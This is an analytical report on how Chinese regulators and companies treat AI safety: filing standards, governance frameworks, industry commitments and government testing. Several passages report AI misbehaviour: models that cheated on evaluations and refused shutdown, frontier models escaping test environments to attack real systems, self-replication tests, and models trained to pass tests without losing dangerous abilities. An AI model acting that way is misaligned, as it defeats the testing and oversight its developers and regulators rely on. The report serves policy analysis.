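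The 2025 standard omits the warning about severe risks. The government issued the standard in April 2025, the same month President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The omission may just reflect a division of labour, because the committee had started a separate document on AI risks in September 2024. Still, developers preparing a filing now use a standard with no paragraph on severe risks, whereas the earlier standard had one but required no tests for them.

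### What staff learn to call safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which terms appeared near it unusually often in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The top five were "stability", "testing", "rights", "threateningness" and "filing". In American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" were closest to "safety". The Chinese terms had similar scores, so their exact order means little. The study does not cover how engineers talk.

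Under the filing requirements, companies must separate ordinary data labelling from "safety data annotation", which trains a model to give safer answers. The standard recommends that the rules for this work cover all 31 risks, and annotators must pass an assessment that includes the relevant laws. Someone hired to do safety annotation will therefore learn the regulator's list of risks as the definition of the job. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a related draft standard, notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

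The test has also created work for agencies that help companies pass it, according to Woo, a Wall Street Journal reporter. These agencies could spread their own question banks and filters from firm to firm, much as personnel managers and lawyers spread their practices in Edelman's account.

This is still indirect evidence about what people believe. An engineer can spend all day on political test questions because the rules require her company to do that work, while privately worrying much more about a model that copies itself.

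### Severe risks in official documents

In September 2025, TC260 and China's national computer emergency team published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding guidance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the framework covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, the misuse of open-source models, and loss of human control. It grades risks by how intelligent a system is, where people use it, and on what scale.

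The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the new version a significant evolution in the risks covered, and also noted the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* followed on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that models have begun to improve themselves and that people may not be able to predict or control the speed and direction of this process, but it also calls innovation the first priority. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, reports that the document discusses models that cheated on evaluations and refused to shut down, and that it also counts foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. The committee has added severe risks to a broad list that still includes political content and supply chains.

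Companies help write these documents. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax were among the drafters of the 2025 filing standard, and Zhipu helped draft its 2024 predecessor. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) mentions companies among the contributors to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Outsiders cannot tell who argued for which clause. For example, a company may have asked for the warning about weapons, opposed it, or had no say in it.

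### What the companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance organised. The signatories pledged to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public", which the Interim Measures already required for most of their public services. They went further than the filing rules by also promising continuous testing, including alignment checks and attempts to break their own safeguards.

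At the World AI Conference in July 2025, an updated version of the commitments added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse risks in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one. Zhang and colleagues think the new wording may refer to catastrophic misuse. If so, it widened the scope of the commitments. But the passages they quote include no threshold and no required response to a bad assessment result.

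The update came three months after Xi's remarks to the Politburo, which is consistent with state influence. But Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so Chinese companies could also have taken the idea from foreign competitors. Zhipu's promise at Seoul to publish a framework is the clearest case of an earlier commitment that Chinese rules might have displaced. Zhipu was not among the twelve companies that METR counted as having published one, but neither was Mistral, which had also signed, so Chinese rules are not needed to explain Zhipu's absence.

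The most detailed Chinese framework came from outside the large commercial developers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, a developer should add protection and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line", and may have to restrict the model's release or further development if it crosses a "red line". The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and the framework recommends specific tests, such as WMDP-Bio for hazardous biological knowledge.

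This closely resembles the Western frameworks, but it is meant as a model for other developers and binds only companies that adopt it. The laboratory had also helped draft the 2024 filing requirements. Its staff have therefore worked on safety in both senses, and they may be more likely than any official order to spread the newer sense among developers.

### What the companies do

There is much less evidence of practice. Zhang and colleagues repeat a report that DeepSeek has tested whether its models can self-replicate and carry out cyberattacks, but the company did not disclose the evaluations. If the report is right, DeepSeek did safety work without displaying it, the reverse of the usual decoupling. One possible reason is that companies get no credit in the filing process for publishing such results, while a bad result could attract officials' attention. Outsiders can't check how hard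 DeepSeek tried to draw out its models' abilities, or whether the results affected a release.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on its tests of fifteen code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. The tests are better evidence than a pledge because an institute outside the companies measured a severe risk. They show that the state was interested in these risks and had some ability to test for them, but not that the developers changed anything afterwards.

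There is no official account of what the CAC tests during the filing process, although everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to come first. The public also does not know how many applications have stalled, or whether officials have ever held back a model because of a severe risk.

In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China National Radio's website (央广网), Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology centre said that compliance testing still needed improvement. He called for professionals to test regularly for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to test how strong models' guardrails are. Another expert in the report, Li Yangchun, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and official spot checks. Neither mentioned testing whether a model would help with weapons or could escape control.

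### A quick way to spread a norm, or one more filing

There is a good argument that China could spread a severe-risk norm faster than any Western government. The European Code took nine months to draft, and Meta could still refuse to sign it. In China, if the committee wrote a test for help with dangerous pathogens and the CAC made it part of the filing, a company would have to take it before its next launch. Zhang and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want regulators to require evaluations for catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks, and they take the numerical pass marks in the filing standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set such limits. (Two of them, Kodama and Chen, also wrote METR's guide to American and European rules, so the same specialists are carrying this norm between countries.)

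Even if the CAC tested models quickly, it might not test them well. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. In September and October 2026 it completed 133 filings, or about two a day. Severe risks take longer to examine. The British testers spent ten hours searching for one jailbreak in GPT-5.3-Codex. The CAC could make the work manageable by testing only the few most capable models for severe risks.

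The pessimistic argument is that companies would treat the new test for dangerous abilities as they treat the existing content test. For that test, they write their own question banks and fine-tune until the model passes, and they can hire an agency to help. This suits content rules, because the regulator wants a model that reliably gives acceptable answers. It works badly for dangerous abilities, because a company could train its model to refuse the test questions without removing the ability, and users who removed the refusals could still use it.

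Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in five. If the company makes small adjustments that leave the danger in place and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass in five attempts is about 67 per cent. A regulator could reduce this risk by writing the questions itself, keeping them secret, and testing the model with its refusals removed.

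The pessimistic reading fits the record better so far. The 2024 filing requirements included a warning about weapons and self-replication but didn't require companies to test for either, and the next version omitted the warning. Still, companies may have left severe risks out of their filings because no official asked about them, and that could change quickly.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, may be the first real test. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's had done in July. China is also drafting a mandatory national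 standard for agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world. The standard would set a threshold for a severe risk if it required developers to measure whether an agent can escape and to stop a launch at a specified result. It may instead ask mainly for management rules, training records and another question bank, which companies already know how to produce.
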